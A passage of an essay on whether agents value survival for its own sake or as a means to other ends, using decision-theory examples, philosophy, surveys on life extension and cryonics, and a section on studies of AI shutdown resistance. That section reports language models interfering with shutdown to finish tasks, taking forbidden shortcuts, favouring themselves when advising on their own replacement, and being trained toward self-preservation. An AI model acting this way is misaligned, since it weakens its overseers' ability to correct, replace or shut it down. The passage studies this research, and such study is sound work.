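The agents in the first two rows will make all the same choices. But anyone who read the second agent's rewards would probably conclude that it finds life unpleasant and carries on only because it dreads death. With a potential of −10 instead, it would receive a bonus of 1 for each step and 10 for dying, and it would seem to love life and look forward to its end. All these descriptions fit the same preferences, so a large penalty for death in an agent's rewards is not evidence that it places a terminal value on survival. (The third row repeats the mistake of charging an agent for living without making the matching change to death.)

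The equivalence depends on the discount factor. If the agent became less patient, with γ at 0.5, and its rewards stayed the same, the charges would come to 2 for living forever and still 10 for dying at once. Its life would then be worth 9.2 to it with the charges and 1.2 under the original rewards. An agent with the original rewards would accept an offer of 5 to die now, and one with the charges would refuse. With γ at 0.9, both would refuse. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that if an agent usually but not always picks the best action, watching it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its rewards up to a constant.

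That result assumes ideal data, in which the agent's rewards stay the same throughout and observers know exactly how often it takes each action in each state. Experimenters also cannot set a person's patience to a chosen value. Changing the environment is more practical, and Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose environments freely needs only a few of them.

### Breaking the link

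To find out whether survival has terminal value for an agent, the experimenter should change how much survival does for its other ends. If the terminal value of being alive, b, simply adds to V, the value of everything else the agent cares about, then

total value of life = b + [expected V if it lives − expected V if it dies]

The experimenter arranges for the agent's other ends to go equally well whether it lives or dies. The part in brackets is then 0, so any remaining preference for survival must come from b. Yudkowsky's example applies the same test to car keys, and his shopper loses interest in them once the shop has no chocolate.

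The value of the novelist's life fell to 5 when she found a guardian for her child. Now suppose that a friend also offers to finish the book from her notes, with the same 0.5 chance of success, and that the novelist wants only that the book gets written:

| Situation | Value of the novelist's life | Value of the neighbour's life |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 7 | 7 |
| The child has a guardian | 5 | 7 |
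| The friend will also finish the book | 2 | 7 |

The treatment is now worth 1.2 to the novelist and still 4.2 to her neighbour. If the treatment involves effort or discomfort equivalent to a loss of 3 for each of them, only the neighbour will take it. The test requires some effort or discomfort, because an agent that doesn't care whether it survives might otherwise accept the treatment.

G. E. Moore used a similar method in *Principia Ethica* (1903) to find out what is good in itself, asking what value a thing would have if it existed alone. Lee's empty life is a test of this sort. Moore's method needs no experiment, which is useful when an experiment would involve somebody's death. But it relies on people's ability to imagine the thing alone, and someone who tries to imagine bare existence may instead imagine a particular experience, such as a quiet afternoon. It also concerns what is good,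 whereas the broken link concerns what an agent wants. For example, Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan would have little value in an otherwise empty universe, but its owner may still treasure it for its own sake.

Both methods can miss a terminal value that depends on something else. For example, a woman may want to be alive for its own sake, but only while she has something to do. If we take away all her projects to test whether she still wants to live, the wish disappears because we have removed the condition it depends on. A better test would be to leave her the projects but arrange for them to succeed equally well without her.

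Breaking the link between survival and an agent's other ends can also make survival seem valued for itself when it isn't. The agent may keep protecting itself out of habit, because it hasn't noticed that its reasons are gone, or because it doesn't believe the experimenter. It may also expect to acquire new ends later, which gives survival option value. For people, some links can't be broken, since a mother who wants to watch her child grow up has to be alive to do so. An experimenter can at most weaken such links and see whether the wish to live weakens in proportion.

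### Longer lives, with and without health

Surveys about life extension do something like this by changing how good the extra years would be. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 56% said they would not and 38% said they would, although 68% thought that most other people would. The question did not promise good health throughout the longer life. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner et al., 2016), more people wanted to reach 120 or beyond when the question guaranteed their mental and physical health.

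The derived view predicts this, because extra years are worth more if they contain more of what a person values. But someone who also placed a moderate terminal value on survival would give the same answers. Suppose a person expects the contents of thirty extra years to be worth −5 in poor health and 5 in good health. If being alive adds a bonus of 2, the totals become −3 and 7. With or without the bonus, the person refuses the years in poor health and accepts them in good health. The surveys therefore count against the claim that people would accept extra years in any condition, but they don't show whether people give survival a small bonus or none.

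People who say yes without any guarantee of health don't necessarily value survival for itself either, since they may expect to stay healthy. A more revealing question would be whether thirty extra years in a dreamless coma, with no chance of waking and no burden on anyone else, would be better than dying now. It would be hard to describe someone who consistently preferred the coma, and would pay something for it, without attributing to them a terminal value of survival. But the question would still be hypothetical, and people can be poor judges of what they would actually choose.

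### Shutting down before or after the task

Experimenters can separate survival from the other goals it serves much more easily for a language model than for a person. They can rewrite the model's task, tell it that a replacement is equally good, and repeat the same situation a thousand times. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to find out why some models resist being shut down.

Much of this work started from an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. A model was partway through a series of maths problems when it learned that it was about to be shut down, and some models interfered with the shutdown. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, published in July 2025, researchers built a similar setting and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of conditions:

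| Conditions | Share of runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction to allow it | 7% |
| The model has an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The instruction says that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The model also learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

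A model that looked around before complying counted as not complying. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

In the last row, the problems were already finished, so staying on did nothing for the task. The resistance disappeared, even though the researchers hadn't clarified the instructions. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3%. This is good evidence that the resistance in the original setting came from the task.

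Complying with an instruction to shut down doesn't show that the models place no terminal value on survival, because a stronger tendency to follow instructions could have outweighed a weak preference for staying on. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference. They also found that Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, in which case it may not have believed that anything was at stake.

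One critic of the study objected to blaming the models' resistance on unclear instructions. The critic thought the models had reasoned that staying on would help them finish the task, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. If so, the resistance was an example of instrumental convergence, and more cases should follow as models take on longer tasks. One reply was that the models may have reasoned only about the task in front of them, without any general tendency to preserve themselves. The difference matters for predicting what future models will do, but on either account the models resisted for the sake of the task, so neither account implies that they valued survival for itself.

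Clearer instructions don't always remove the resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown so that they could finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. The models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which is surprising because developers normally put standing instructions there. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. A model that will never run again will also never finish its task, so the added resistance need not reflect a wish to survive for its own sake.

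### Taking away the usefulness

Another way to break the link is to leave the self-protective act available but make it useless. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes close to this. It tested ten models on seven kinds of office and computing work, such as completing an analysis before a machine is decommissioned. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which could involve such things as keeping a system running or taking extra resources. The researchers varied the conditions one at a time and ran 1,680 trials.

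The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of trials, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Two conditions permitted the shortcut and differed only in whether it helped with the task. The models took it in about 8% of trials when it helped and about one in 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate from 4 trials in 210 to 37. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference.

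If the models had wanted the shortcut for its own sake, it should have stayed attractive after it stopped being useful. The result therefore favours the explanation that they wanted it as a means to something else. It is weaker evidence about survival, because only some of the shortcuts involved keeping anything running, and that was usually a training run or a machine, which a model might not regard as itself. Base rates were also low, and there were three trials for each combination of model, task and condition.

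### Changing which side the model is on

Studies so far have mostly tested whether a model will stop working. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to advise on their own replacement. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company could keep its present system or switch to one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the present system and once as the proposed successor.

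Switching systems has costs, so a refusal to switch isn't by itself evidence of self-preservation. By this measure, a model showed self-preservation if it recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but replacing it when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their recommendations this way in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Reversals were most common when the successor was only slightly better, and models often mentioned the costs of switching when they were the old system but dismissed them when they were the new one.

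The scores were the same both times, so they can't explain the reversals. When the models judged the same scenarios as outsiders, their verdicts were closer to those of the proposed successor, so for the models with the most reversals, the distortion came mainly from the system facing replacement. Wanting the work done well doesn't explain the reversals either, since the successor was better at the work.

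A terminal value of survival would explain the reversals, but so would role-playing. A barrister can argue for the prosecution on Monday and the defence on Tuesday without valuing either verdict for itself. A model that reads "you are the deployed system" may treat defending that system as its job. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure doesn't reveal underlying motives. They also show that a low rate of reversals doesn't always indicate good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement even by some models with worse scores.

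In a more informative variation, the researchers described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the present system, the same model with further training, and reversals by one Qwen model fell from 76.6% to 67.9%. When they called it a competitor, reversals rose to 81.4%. Only the successor's relation to the model had changed, not its quality. So part of what the model was defending, or acting as if it was defending, seems to have been something a closely related model could carry on.

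### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho (2026) investigated this more directly in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained copies of five models, each to use "I" for one thing: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the process currently running, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The training texts described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no wishes or value judgements, such as a claim that ceasing to exist would be bad.

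Then a maintainer proposed to end one of these things permanently. The scenario ruled out any difference in performance, reliability or cost, so the model had no task-related reason to object. In every case, models became more likely to reject a proposal to end whatever they had learned to call "I". The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Models resisted most other proposals less than before, so the training hadn't just made them more opposed to change in general.

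Of all these experiments, this one produced the result that looks most like a preference for survival that remains when the work no longer depends on the model surviving. The preference even varies with what the model takes itself to be. A maintainer proposed shutting down a model that identified with its weights and deleting those weights. The model approved 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would do the work equally well. Before training, the rates were 47% and 58%, respectively.

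However, the models only stated choices in imaginary situations and had no power to act on them. They had also learned from human texts, in which characters who are about to cease to exist usually object. A model that has learned to say "I end when these weights are gone" might object as those characters do, without ranking outcomes by whether it survives. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether the preference for survival persists across many kinds of situation, and whether the model gives up other things it values in order to survive.

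The original models approved their own replacement only about half the time, although the scenario gave them no task-related reason to refuse. This might be a mild preference for survival, but a cautious adviser might also refuse to approve the permanent deletion of somebody else's model when nothing would be gained by it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the original models the same proposal about a different model.

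Researchers can also deliberately strengthen such behaviour through training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports training models on answers that argued for keeping the model in operation. Some answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing, and others gave only practical reasons, such as the loss of unfinished work. In 36 test conversations, training on a rewritten set of answers with the personal stake produced the strongest self-preservation. The practical reasons would justify valuing survival only as a means, so it seems to matter whether a model learns to speak of its survival as its own concern. A model could come to value survival for itself after first valuing it as a means, as some people do with money, but the conversations show only how the models argue, which does not establish what they want.

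*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier and more dramatic studies of self-preservation, and calls their evidence weakly positive. In one of them, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so a model that was only solving the assigned problem would have behaved the same way as one trying to survive. It also notes that both studies looked only at sudden threats. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have reason to prepare long before anyone mentioned shutting it down, and neither study tested for such preparation.

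## Whether better reasoning changes how much a life is valued

A person who refuses a life-saving treatment may care little about living, or may have underestimated how much staying alive would help the things she cares about. The novelist's life is worth 7 to her, but if she forgot about her child while deciding on a treatment, she would choose as if it were worth 5. Would agents that reason better value their own lives more?

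In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, of whether inventions like the combustion engine are worth the deaths they cause, someone asked if a purely rational mind would value life less or more. One commenter replied that we can't tell how much a mind values life just from knowing that it is rational. Another accepted this but thought a rational mind would better account for its other values when valuing its own life. For example, someone with an arm trapped under a boulder may be unable to cut it off, or may do it too late, because the pain is immediate while most of what they have to live for is in the future. A more rational agent would act as if it valued life more and pain less.

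When somebody objected that the question had been about terminal values, the second commenter replied that the unqualified phrase "the value of life" means the total, both terminal and instrumental. Both sides can then be right. The first claims that rationality doesn't determine how much an agent wants anything for its own sake, so two perfectly rational agents could value their lives at 7 and 700. The second claims that rationality helps an agent work out what survival contributes to its other ends. An agent could therefore come to value its life more by correcting a mistake about that contribution, without any change in its ends.

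### Can reason criticise an end?

The first claim goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason tells people what is true and what causes what, but can't by itself make them want anything. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to take a useless medicine because she thinks it works. But in his view, a person who knows the facts and doesn't mind dying has made no mistake.

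Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, is a modern view similar to Hume's. It is weaker than Hume's because it allows that a very intelligent agent might have irrational goals.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit uses "desire-based" for theories like Hume's, on which all reasons for acting come from what people want. He describes a man who wants medical treatment to restore his health, wants his health so that he can finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it so that he will be famous after his death. If the man wants the fame for its own sake, then on a desire-based theory he can reason about whether the treatment will work and whether the art will make him famous, but he can have no further reason to want the fame.

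Parfit thinks he can. On his value-based theory, reasons come from facts that make something worth wanting, whether or not anyone wants it. For instance, if one of two ordeals would be more painful, that is a reason to prefer the other. He thinks the most important practical reasons are reasons for having the desires people act on, and that desire-based theories can't account for those reasons.

Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will mind it when it comes. He has no false beliefs and can plan well, but his preference seems irrational. A follower of Hume could reply that it seems so only because no real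 person is like this, so we suspect some hidden confusion. Bostrom doesn't say whether the man is irrational, because his thesis requires only that such a man could be intelligent.

Even if Parfit is right, his example doesn't show how much anyone should value survival for its own sake. Nearly everyone agrees that agony is worth avoiding, but philosophers disagree about whether life itself is worth having. Finnis thinks it is, while Raz thinks life is good only for what it contains. The novelist has a reason to want to be alive for its own sake if Finnis is right, but she has none if Raz is, and then thinking more clearly might reduce her 2 to 0.

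Reasoning can also change ends on some desire-based theories. According to these theories, people have reason to do whatever they would be motivated to do if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Suppose the novelist imagines thirty years in a dreamless coma and, on reflection, no longer has bare survival as an end. Another woman might reflect in the same way and still want the thirty years, and on these theories neither need be mistaken.

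### The climber and the boulder

The second claim is easier to test with numbers. Suppose a climber will die unless he cuts off his trapped arm or rescuers reach him. The rest of his life is worth 100 to him, dying is worth 0, and losing the arm costs him 10. If he cuts it off today, he has a 0.9 chance of surviving, so this is worth

0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

If he waits until tomorrow he will be weaker, and his chance of surviving the amputation will be only 0.7. Let r be the chance that rescuers arrive before then and save both him and his arm. Waiting is worth

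r × 100 + (1 − r) × (0.7 × 100 − 10) = 60 + 40r

This is more than 80 only if r is above 0.5, so he should wait only if rescue by tomorrow is more likely than not.

Now suppose that, in his fear, he thinks only of the pleasures of the next few weeks, which are worth 10. Cutting off his arm then seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so dying looks better. He still cares about his children and his work, but he has left their value out of the decision. The amputation is worth doing if the rest of his life is worth more than about 11, so in this example the mistake changes his decision only if he overlooks nearly nine-tenths of what he has to live for.

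He can also go wrong after counting the full 100, by giving too much weight to pain that is about to happen. Suppose that the amputation seems to cost 40 if he has to do it today, but only 10 if he plans to do it on a later day. Suppose also that no rescue is coming and that his chance of surviving the amputation falls by 0.2 each day:

| Day | Chance of surviving if he cuts today | Cutting today seems worth | Cutting tomorrow seems worth | What he does |
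|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | Waits |
| 2 | 0.7 | 30 | 40 | Waits |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | Waits |
| 4 | 0.3 | −10 | 0 | Gives up |

On each of the first three days, he would rather cut off his arm than die, but he intends to do it the next day, so someone watching him might conclude that he didn't much want to live. If he assigned the amputation the same disutility of 10 whenever he did it, he would see that waiting saves him no pain and lowers his chance of survival by 0.2, a loss worth 20. He would then cut off his arm on the first day.

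The climber is wrong about what he will do, even if minding today's pain more than tomorrow's is just another preference, which Hume would not call a mistake. If he could predict his own behaviour, he would see that waiting today would lead him to wait again on the second day and cut off his arm on the third, because on the fourth he would no longer be willing to. Cutting it off on the third day is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to him today, which is less than the 50 from doing it at once. He would therefore do it at once, even though he dreads the pain as much as before.

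### Keeping the choice open

People can also undervalue their lives by forgetting that they will be able to choose again later. Burri (2021), in *The option value of life*, takes this idea from the theory of investment. In her example, a student finishing a PhD wants a new laptop whose expected benefits exceed its price, but in four days she will hear whether she has got a job that comes with one. She should wait, because waiting does her little harm, she can't easily undo the purchase, and the news may change her mind. Death can't be undone at all, whereas someone who stays alive can reconsider.

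Suppose a patient will soon die of an illness unless she starts a treatment, which she can stop at any time. The first month costs her 1 in discomfort. After that, she will know what the rest of her life would be like. There is a 0.2 chance that it would be worth 10 and a 0.8 chance that it would be worth −4, and dying is worth 0. If she commits herself to continuing whatever happens, her expected utility is

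−1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.2

If she continues only after good news, it is

−1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 1

The treatment is worth starting, even though her future will probably be bad and is bad on average. The difference of 3.2 is the option value of being able to stop.

The result doesn't depend on how bad the bad future would be. If it were worth −400 instead of −4, committing herself would be far worse, but the flexible plan would still be worth 1, because she would never live through that future. Burri calls this the good news principle, adapting it from the economist Ben Bernanke's work on investment. In her model, a person should stay alive to find out more if the chance of good news multiplied by its value is greater than the harm of waiting. Here the product is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the harm of waiting is 1. If the chance of a good future were below 0.1, or the first month were worse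 than −2, the treatment would not be worth starting.

The option is valuable only if she can use it. If the illness might leave her unable to ask to stop treatment, she risks having to live through the bad future. With the numbers above, she needs about a 69% chance of being able to stop when she wants to. Burri therefore argues that making euthanasia available can be a reason to keep someone alive for now. A family that can revisit the decision later can safely ask doctors to sustain a relative in a coma, even if he is unlikely to recover well.

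Leaving out option value makes life look less worthwhile than it is. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck suggest that people who take their own lives often expect the future to be as bleak as the present and ignore the chance that things will improve. They think taboos against suicide might help correct this. Burri accepts that people in such distress rarely reason calmly about their options, so she would rather relieve their suffering and help them see why their situation may not be as dire as it seems.

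### When better reasoning lowers the value

In all these examples, the agent had left out something that favoured living, so correcting the mistake made it value life more. Agents can also overestimate what their survival would add, and correcting that mistake makes them value life less. The novelist thought she had a 0.5 chance of finishing her book if she lived. If she considered how little she had written in ten years, she might reduce this to 0.1. The book would then add 0.6 to the value of her life instead of 3, and the total would fall from 7 to 4.6. An agent that discovers an equally able successor may find that its survival adds nothing to its goal.

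These agents are learning facts as well as reasoning better, and Parfit separates the two. He holds that what people have reason to do depends on the facts, while whether they act rationally depends on their beliefs. If a dangerous treatment would save a man's life but he doesn't know it, he has most reason to take it, though taking it would be irrational. The novelist wasn't necessarily irrational to think her chances were 0.5. But if she had the evidence all along and avoided looking at it, better reasoning alone would have corrected her.

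Burri describes a case in which she thinks people overvalue a longer life because they reason badly. A person can choose to die painlessly in their sleep either tonight or in seven years. If they choose the seven years, they will forget making the choice. They also know that their life as a whole will end up exactly as good as if they had died tonight. Most people Burri has asked say they would strongly prefer to live longer.

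On the deprivation account, they should be indifferent. Burri suggests they are relying on the rule that longer lives are usually better, which is sensible when the future is uncertain but doesn't apply here. They may also have an ingrained aversion to death, which evolution could have made common.

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the preference is reasonable. She describes a man who prefers a longer future to a shorter one with just as much good in it, because he wants to put off the time when everything is over for him. Kamm suggests that the nothingness after death might be bad in itself. Burri replies that if this badness grew forever, it would be infinite however long the person had lived, so a delay of seven years wouldn't reduce it. If it had a limit, the dead would eventually get arbitrarily close to it, however long they had lived. Burri admits that the suggestion might work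 if time itself came to an end. But it would then imply that people who lived long ago were worse off than we are simply because they lived earlier, which is hard to believe.

Burri's reply doesn't show that everyone who prefers the seven years has reasoned badly. She asks only what is in a person's self-interest, and someone who places a fixed extra value on being alive could prefer the extra years for that reason alone. We would have to know why people chose the longer life to say how many would change their minds after thinking it over.

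The commenter on LessWrong thought that a rational person would choose death in very few circumstances. This is plausible for people with dependents and many unfinished projects, since they might overlook these reasons to live, but it doesn't hold for every rational agent. Whether better reasoning would usually make people value their lives more depends on which mistakes they usually make.

### Paying for smaller risks

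Some evidence about these mistakes comes from surveys that ask how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Many estimates of the value of a statistical life are based on such surveys. For small risks, the amount should be almost proportional to the reduction. Someone who would pay 300 kronor to avoid a risk of 4 in 100,000 should pay about 450 to avoid a risk of 6 in 100,000. If she offers 300 for both, her first answer implies a value of 7.5 million kronor for a statistical life and her second implies 5 million.

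This pattern is common. Andersson and Svensson (2007) report in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method* that James Hammitt and John Graham examined 25 such studies in 1999. In most of them, people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but in none was the increase close to proportional. The fact that paying leaves people slightly poorer doesn't explain this. Using the utility functions from Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, Andersson and Svensson calculate that someone should pay 2.498 times as much for a reduction 2.5 times as large if her starting risk is low, and 2.453 times as much even if it is 1 in 100.

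A study of 200 students at Karlstad University in Sweden tested whether people who reason better give more consistent answers. The students had five minutes to answer 17 questions on logic, probability and arithmetic. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 kronor together, the bat cost 100 kronor more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. Ninety per cent got it wrong, nearly all of them answering 10 kronor instead of 5. The students then said how much they would pay each year for a safer bus company, once for a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000 and once for 6 in 100,000.

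Of all the students, 36.5% failed to offer more for the larger reduction. The better reasoners did better on this test too:

| Score on the reasoning test | Offered more for the larger reduction | Average distance from the correct ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | 59% | 0.57 |
| 11 to 16 | 77% | 0.38 |

However, Andersson and Svensson found no relationship between a student's score and how much he or she would pay for safety, although the better reasoners priced it more consistently. This is weak evidence against the idea that better reasoning generally leads people to value their lives more. A sample of 200 students is too small to rule out a modest effect, and what they would pay also depends on how much they care about money.

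The link with consistency could also be explained by effort, since students who tried harder may have done better on both parts of the experiment. Andersson and Svensson think this is less likely, because how close a student came to the correct ratio depended mainly on the probability questions, not the arithmetic ones. In Hammitt and Graham's own survey, however, people who answered a probability question correctly were no more consistent than the rest, though people who felt confident in their answers were. Andersson and Svensson (2014), in *Scale sensitivity and question order in the contingent valuation method*, also found that cognitive ability made more difference when people considered the larger reduction first.

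Poor reasoning may not be the main problem. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the reductions in these surveys may be too small to mean anything to people. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* suggests that strong emotion about a dreaded outcome could make people disregard even large differences in probability. If so, someone might understand the numbers perfectly and still offer the same amount for both reductions because she is thinking about the crash and not its probability.

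### Signing up for cryonics

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after they die, in the hope that future technology will revive them. It offers a small chance of a much longer life at a definite cost, so it might show how people act on what they think their lives are worth. In 2014 Scott Alexander, a blogger who ran surveys of LessWrong's readers, compared experienced members with newcomers, who had been in the community for less than six months and had earned no points from other users for their posts.

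| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that cryonics would work | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

The experienced members thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, but were more likely to have signed up for it. The difference between the two groups' estimates was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it, but the previous year's survey had shown the same pattern, with estimates of 15% from newcomers and 12% from experienced members. Alexander concluded that experienced members were less credulous than newcomers but better at taking ideas seriously.

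At a 21% chance of success, signing up is worthwhile if revival would be worth at least 4.8 times the cost of signing up. At 15%, it would have to be worth at least 6.7 times the cost. So if both groups valued a second life equally and acted on their estimates, we would expect the newcomers to sign up more often. Perhaps the newcomers hadn't considered the value of a second life when deciding whether to fill in the forms. That would fit the second commenter's claim that people often fail to propagate their values.

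But the surveys can't show that learning to reason better made the difference. Long-standing members may be older and richer, or may procrastinate less, and they had more time to complete the arrangements. People who find cryonics appealing may also be more likely to stay on a forum where others discuss it. Several readers raised similar objections, and one pointed out that the analysis treats time spent on LessWrong as a measure of rationality. Another asked for separate estimates from members who had signed up and those who hadn't. An average estimate of 15% could mean that the 13% who signed up were very optimistic and everyone else thought cryonics was almost hopeless.

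People who spend a lot of time with such arguments also still disagree about them. In the *ACX 2021 survey* of readers of Alexander's later blog, about 45% said they had not signed up for cryonics and did not intend to. They could all have been reasoning well. Someone who thinks cryonics has a 15% chance of working may still turn it down because she wouldn't want to wake up centuries after everyone she loved had died.

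### Believing that there is no self

Parfit found death less bad after he stopped believing that personal identity involves a deep fact. Many Buddhists similarly hold that no self persists through a person's life, so death has no self to destroy. They expect people who understand this to fear death less and to give their own lives less priority over other people's. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions by surveying Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

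The monastics, who were monks and nuns in training, professed the doctrine that there is no lasting self. When asked how similar they would be in five years to who they were now, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), all of them answered 0. About 95% said the doctrine helped them cope with the thought of death. Yet when asked what would frighten them about dying in a year, they feared the destruction of the self far more than the other groups did. They averaged 5.74 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Senior Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23.

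Nichols and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could instead give it to a stranger with the same illness, whose life it might prolong by anything from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72.1% would keep the medicine in every case, even when the stranger would gain at least ten times as much life as they would. The figure was 34.3% for the Hindus, 31.2% for the nonreligious Americans and 25.7% for the Christians.

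The monastics feared death more only in some ways. When Nichols and colleagues combined all the aspects of fear they measured, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups. The monastics' belief in an afterlife was no weaker than that of the other religious groups, so weaker belief does not explain their greater fear.

Nichols and colleagues think that memory and anticipation give everyone, including monastics, a strong feeling of being the same person throughout life. Someone who remembers his first kiss will feel that it happened to him, whatever he believes about the self. The doctrine may have removed the monastics' belief in a self that passes from one life to the next, but not this feeling. Death would then seem to end the only self they felt they had. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an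 innate belief that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

If this explanation is right, the monastics have failed to propagate a belief, as the climber failed to propagate his values. They deny that there is a lasting self but don't carry this conclusion through to what they fear or would give up. By their own tradition's standards, more complete reasoning would make them value their lives less, whereas it would make the climber value his more.

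Nichols and colleagues studied only one Buddhist tradition, and they compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned the doctrine, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. People can also learn a doctrine without becoming better at reasoning. Nichols and colleagues suggest other explanations for the choices about the medicine, too. The monastics may have answered more honestly than the others, or they may have thought that they would do more good in the world than a random stranger, in which case they would have kept the medicine at least partly for the sake of other people.
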